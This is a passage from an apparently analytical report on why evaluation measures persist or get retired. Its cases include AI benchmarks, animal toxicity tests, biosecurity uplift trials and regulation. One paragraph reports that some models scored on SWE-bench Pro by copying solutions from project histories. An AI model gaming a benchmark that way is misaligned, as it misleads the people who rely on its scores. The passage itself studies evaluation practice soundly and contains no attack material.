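Part of the gap arises because a high success rate without AI leaves less room for a large relative improvement. If 55.3% of people can already grow the cells without AI, perfect help could raise the success rate only 1.8-fold, to 100%. On a set of problems where people score 10% without AI, a tenfold improvement is possible. But this can't explain why AI had no visible effect on completing the whole process, where there was plenty of room to improve.

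A more important reason is probably that a computer problem ends with an answer, which a model can supply. In the computer trial, the models often did better alone than with novices. In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something goes wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help.

Novices also often lack the knowledge to catch a model's mistakes. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic reported errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A test that grades only the model's answers can't measure this difference between users.

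Questions and computer tasks are therefore better evidence of what advice a model can give than of what a novice can do with it. A fourfold gain in accuracy on these tests doesn't mean that a novice is four times as likely to succeed in a laboratory, let alone that an attack is four times as likely.

The laboratory trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It ended before any model in the VCT table was released, and newer models can do much more of a long task on their own. People have also had another year to learn to use AI models. Both changes probably increase how much a model without safeguards can help.

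Safeguards work in the other direction, and companies have strengthened theirs since the trials. In the computer trial, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards of the time. Nobody can work out the net effect for today's public models from data collected in 2025. Researchers can quickly rerun a benchmark on a new model, but a laboratory trial takes months and requires novice participants and laboratory space.

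Neither trial bears much on CB-2, which concerns skilled teams with plenty of money. A model could save an experienced group weeks of work even if it is of little use to a beginner who can't keep cells alive.

### Do any rules name a test?

Regulators wrote LD50 boundaries into chemical labeling laws, which helped keep that measure in use. By contrast, none of the three main sets of AI rules for reporting biological tests has so far named a benchmark.

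STREAM is a voluntary standard, published in 2025, for reporting chemical and biological tests. Companies that follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, what settings they used, how people performed on it and how the result affected their conclusions. A company could meet the standard with WMDP, the VCT or a private test, as long as it described the test properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Each report included useful details that the others left out.

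California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the thresholds and tests. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It goes further than California's law by requiring evaluations to be at least state of the art. It lists suitable methods, such as sets of questions, longer tasks and trials of human uplift, but doesn't specify which test to run. A company that relied on WMDP alone for a leading model would have trouble arguing that its evaluations were state of the art.

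One part of the code could still encourage companies to keep old tests. It lets them do less work on a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and they can use scores on quick benchmarks to help show the similarity. Both models need scores on the same benchmarks, so a test that a company has already run on all its earlier models is more convenient than a better one that it would have to go back and run on them. The extra work is small if the company still has the old model, but outside evaluators may no longer have access to it.

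## What kept the measures in place and what displaced them

Of the six measures, only the LD50 test and SWE-bench Verified have clearly lost their default status. In both cases the organisation behind the test withdrew it and had a replacement to recommend. BLEU, the Draize test and the skin allergy tests have lost some of that status, and ImageNet accuracy has lost very little.

| Measure | Introduced | First serious published criticism | Lost default status | Who could withdraw it | What replaced it | What survived |
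|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2002 | 2006 | Partly, since about 2022 | Nobody | COMET and other learned metrics | BLEU scores printed beside newer ones |
| ImageNet accuracy | 2010 | 2019–20 | Not yet | Nobody, once the images were public | Nothing, though other tests joined it | Top-1 accuracy on the 2012 labels |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | By early 2026 | 2026 | OpenAI, in effect | SWE-bench Pro for under five months, then a mix of tests | Scores on independent websites |
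| LD50 test | 1927 (OECD guideline 1981) | By 1981 | 2002 | OECD countries together | Three tests that use fewer animals | Hazard classes defined by LD50 |
| Draize eye test | 1944 (OECD guideline 1981) | 1971 | Partly (in the EU, 2016) | OECD countries together | Fixed combinations of laboratory tests | The rabbit test as a last resort |
| Skin allergy tests | By 1981 (guinea pigs), by 2001 (mice) | By 2001 (guinea pigs), 2018 (mice) | Partly (in the EU, by 2021) | OECD countries together | Fixed combinations of laboratory tests | Both animal guidelines |

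### Which causes fit the cases?

The next table compares the six cases on six things that might explain why a measure lost its place.

| Possible cause | BLEU | ImageNet | SWE-bench Verified | LD50 | Draize | Skin allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criticism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready replacement | From 2020 | From 2020 | Doubtful | From 1992 | From 2022 | From 2021 |
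| Steward withdrew it | No steward | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated comparison with real outcomes | Yes | No | No | No | No | One large comparison |
| Outside pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change in the thing measured | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Lost default status** | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Criticism can't explain the differences, because all six measures had plenty of it. It may not even have persuaded the people who decided to drop the LD50 guideline. Two decades after toxicologists had attacked the guideline's science, OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) asked governments to delete it, but still described the original version as scientifically sound and said its fault was neglecting animal suffering.

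Criticism can also soften as others repeat it. In the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues told researchers to stop using BLEU. Four years later, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* cites the same contest as recommending newer metrics "alongside BLEU".

Having a replacement available was not enough to displace ImageNet's original labels or the LD50 test, and it was slow to displace BLEU. Hardly anyone adopted the corrected ImageNet labels, though they were free. The LD50 test stayed in use for ten years after its first alternative was approved. Years after COMET's release, Cavalin and colleagues still wrote that learned metrics would eventually replace BLEU and related metrics.

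Measures were sometimes dropped without a good replacement. AI companies left SWE-bench Verified for a benchmark that turned out to be about 30% broken, and the EU banned animal tests of cosmetic ingredients before anything could fully replace the Draize rabbit test. But most regulators won't give up a safety test until they have another result to use, which largely explains why the Draize test lasted.

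**A steward willing to withdraw the measure** fits the outcomes best, since the two measures that were displaced are the two whose stewards acted. ImageNet's score stayed in use after its organisers ended their contest, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because they never asked anyone to stop using the score. BLEU is clearer evidence against it, because it lost ground without a steward.

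The stewards' role in displacing these measures is also hard to judge. The OECD acted after years of public pressure, and OpenAI acted when scores were already clustering near the top. Each may have ended the use of a measure that was already in trouble.

SWE-bench Pro, in effect a seventh case, suggests that influential users can sometimes act in place of a benchmark's steward. Scale AI owned the benchmark, but OpenAI retracted its own recommendation of it in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI named no successor this time, and within weeks xAI launched a model without a Pro score.

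**Repeated comparison with real outcomes** seems to affect how good the new measure is more than whether the old one is displaced. Translation researchers have compared metrics with human ratings every year since 2008, yet their reliance on BLEU alone was still growing in 2020. The LD50 test and SWE-bench Verified were displaced without any such programme. But COMET and the new skin allergy tests had to match human data, whereas the new eye tests had to match results from rabbits.

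Even a successor chosen this way can become another unexamined default. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes COMET as dominant in ranking systems and notes that critics now warn against relying on it alone, much as earlier critics warned about BLEU.

**Outside pressure** helped against all three animal tests. In its guidance on the LD50 replacements, the OECD (2001) names concern for animals as the driving force behind their development. The Draize test faced one of the best-known campaigns, but the OECD didn't approve a complete replacement until 42 years after Henry Spira's advertisement. Pressure can raise money and change laws, but it can't make a new test's results agree with the old one's. BLEU and SWE-bench Verified both lost favor without any public campaign.

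The AI models being measured can change quickly, because developers train new ones and sometimes optimize them for the test itself. But a solvent is as poisonous to rats today as it was in 1981, so the LD50 test could never saturate and would not have fallen out of use on its own.

AI benchmarks can also stay in use after they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks, most of them in active use, and judged 29 highly saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found that MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still had some influence although they no longer separated strong models well.

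A developer that is catching up has good reason to keep reporting a saturated benchmark, because its scores there look close to the leaders'. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Indian models get their strongest results on those two tests.

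The best explanation for why some measures were displaced is probably that their stewards acted and users had a replacement they could adopt at once. The OECD and OpenAI each acted and offered such a replacement. ImageNet's organisers ended their contest without recommending a better score. WMT recommended better metrics but had no authority over BLEU. For eye and skin testing, however, the OECD approved new tests but kept the animal guidelines. SWE-bench Pro shows that both conditions aren't always necessary.

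### The limits of six cases

These cases are well known because the measures lasted or because dropping them made news, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often measures become locked in. A fair sample would include measures that people dropped without announcing it, which are hard to find. Even a missing score is ambiguous, since a company may leave out MMLU because it is saturated, because running it costs money, or because another test makes its model look better.

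The larger study has a similar gap. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers, but took from those reports only the benchmarks that appeared in at least five, so a test that two companies tried and abandoned would not qualify. The survey also covers only text benchmarks with usable public results.

The six cases are not independent. The OECD maintains all three animal tests, and they share an agreement on accepting data, so a peculiarity of the OECD could look like a general rule of chemical testing. BLEU and ImageNet accuracy both became established in academic machine learning, among people with similar publishing habits.

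The date a measure was displaced depends on what counts as a default. Specialists stopped recommending BLEU around 2022, but papers still report it. The LD50 test lasted 21 years after the 1981 criticism, but only ten after its first alternative was approved. Judged by company announcements, SWE-bench Verified stopped being the default within months of OpenAI's audit, but Epoch AI upgraded its software for running the benchmark in the same month that OpenAI abandoned it.

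The broad contrast holds under any of these choices, because change took months or a few years for SWE-bench Verified and decades for the others. The evidence doesn't support finer claims, such as that AI benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster and faster. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to estimate a typical benchmark lifetime. Researchers would first have to agree on what makes a benchmark useful and collect dated scores for many benchmarks.

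### Habit and rule

Lock-in can come from habit or from a rule. Researchers kept reporting BLEU and ImageNet accuracy out of habit. They could leave these measures out, but they risked irritating a reviewer or publishing a result that readers could not compare with others. Rules kept the LD50 test in place, because a company that left it out might be unable to sell its product.

The difference shows up in the worked example from the start, in which a user's payoff was the measure's validity plus 0.6 times the share of others using it. Under habit, switching becomes more attractive as others switch, and a user will switch alone once the old measure's validity drops below 0.2. Now suppose a regulator refuses results from the new test, which lowers the company's payoff by 2, and that the old test has become worthless and every other company has switched. The old test's payoff is then 0 and the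 new one's is 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.6, so the company still runs the old test.

A measure that people use out of habit can decline slowly, as BLEU has, while one required by a rule can stay in full use until the rule changes. But one decision can then move everybody off the required measure. The OECD, for example, set an end date for the LD50 guideline, which no organisation could have done for BLEU.

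That decision can take a very long time because the countries have to agree. A regulator with a special need can delay all the others, as the demand for single LD50 estimates did. The rule-makers may also settle for adding the new test without removing the old one, as the OECD has done for eye damage and skin allergy. National regulators and companies then choose which test to use, and habit rather than the rule keeps the old one in use, as it did with the regulators who went on preferring guinea pig tests.

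SWE-bench Verified was a habit too, but so few companies shared it that OpenAI's departure worked almost like a rule change.

### Retiring a benchmark on purpose

Most AI benchmarks have no plan for their own end. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that their users won't supply one, because a company has little reason to retire a test on which its model looks good, and changing tests breaks the continuity of its rankings. They give seven reasons for retiring a benchmark:

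- scores near the ceiling
- answers in the training data
- badly balanced data
- too many labelling errors
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels whose meaning has changed

A benchmark's developers would review it regularly and, if necessary, publish a notice saying which parts to stop using and when, what to use instead, and how to interpret old scores. If they couldn't or wouldn't, a government agency or industry panel could do so, with a right of appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of such notices for safety-critical tests and require companies to update their model cards.

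They set no numerical thresholds, so two honest panels could disagree about the same benchmark. Their sample notices are fictional, although the faults described are real. In one, an institution withdraws parts of the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI gave up on Verified three months after that date. A retirement notice therefore needs to include a check on the replacement at least as much as a case against the old test.

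Epoch AI's "Flawed" label on SWE-bench Verified is about the nearest real equivalent to a third party's notice.

#### Can a formula decide?

Akhtar and colleagues want developers to write retirement criteria into a benchmark when they design it, and they offer a number that could serve as one. Their saturation index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models:

*S* = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²).

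The saturation score approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the statistical noise, and a test that scores 0.7 or higher counts as highly saturated. The noise estimate uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the comparison.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. The index is 0.96 on a test of 500 questions and 0.36 on a test of 250,000. The larger test does detect smaller differences, but one of the study's main findings, that larger tests are less saturated, follows partly from the formula.

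The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. A steward could therefore justify keeping or retiring a benchmark by choosing a different setting.

Their findings about prevention are also weaker than they sound. They report that keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't protect it from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the more consistent predictors in a model that combined many factors.

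*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a gentler mechanism for combining many benchmarks into one score. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates models, how many models have taken it and how recent those models are. A test that separates models very well (0.9) but has results from few models (0.2), most of them old (0.3), gets a weight of only 0.054. As leading models' scores on a test converge, its weight falls towards zero, so nobody has to announce that it is being retired. But this changes only the combined score, and companies can still advertise their results on the original test.

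#### Dates and versions

Claims about a benchmark can have an expiry date, just as the benchmark itself can. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose questions on which the models of 24 August 2026 scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on its public board were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The questions still put models in a sensible order, but the description of their difficulty was out of date. The paper concludes that such a description should carry a date, and it publishes each question's difficulty so that others can choose a new set.

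Version numbers are already common, and they needn't deter users. MLPerf Training, which tests how fast computers train AI models, adds new tests in numbered rounds. MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs it, reported a record number of submissions for version 5.0, which introduced a larger language model.

But if every test version changes at once, readers can't track progress. In July 2026, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) compared the coding firm Cognition's new model with its rivals on Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published in November, uses Terminal-Bench 4.1, FrontierCode 2.0 and three other tests. The two tables share no test version and no model, so readers can't use them to measure progress over those four months. Running one July model on the November tests would have linked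 the two tables.

#### Reporting old and new together

The computer industry has gone further. SPEC (the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation), which publishes tests of processor speed, has replaced its main suite several times since the 1990s, according to its *Retired Benchmarks* page. It retired its 2006 suite in January 2018, even though companies had published more than 43,000 results on it by the time SPEC announced its successor in 2017.

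For the next change, SPEC published a timetable:

| Period in 2026 | Rule for results on SPEC's website |
|---|---|
| Until 10 August | Companies could submit results on the 2017 suite, the 2026 suite or both |
| 10 August to 2 November | Any 2017 result needed a 2026 result from the same computer configuration |
| After 2 November | SPEC accepted no new 2017 results |

SPEC said it wanted the middle period so that it could fill its website with results for the new suite. Without those results, early adopters would have nothing to compare their new scores with. SPEC retired the 2017 suite on schedule in November. Anyone who now publishes a result from it must say plainly that the suite is retired, though companies can still use it privately.

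It is unclear how much the joint reporting added, since SPEC would have closed the old suite to new results in November anyway. Companies could also avoid the rule by publishing their 2017 results elsewhere. Still, this was a trial of a planned changeover, and the old suite did not remain SPEC's official test for long.

In the worked example, users might report both measures even without a rule requiring it. A user who does so can be compared with everyone. If readers use the better number, that user's payoff is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, minus the cost of running a second test. Reporting only the old measure has a payoff of 1.1, so reporting both is better if the second test costs less than 0.3.

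The assumption about readers is the weak point. Adding a COMET score to a translation paper took little effort, but an author gained little from it while readers kept comparing BLEU scores. SPEC could insist because it controlled the website where companies wanted their results to appear. Someone who has only put a dataset online has no such control over its users, although a conference or a popular ranking site might.

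Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a version that needs no new benchmark. Anyone who publishes a coding score would also publish the results of any audit and, if part of the test is cleaner than the rest, a second score on that part. OpenAI and Anthropic already warn in notes to their results that models may have memorised some tasks, but they still report the headline scores. A second score would show how much memorisation affects those scores. Outsiders often can't calculate one, because OpenAI announced how many tasks it had found broken in Verified and Pro without publishing a verdict on each task.

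Reporting two scores takes little extra work when the test is software, because a company can run a finished model again. The same approach would have been a bad way to retire the LD50 test, because every chemical would have needed two groups of rats.
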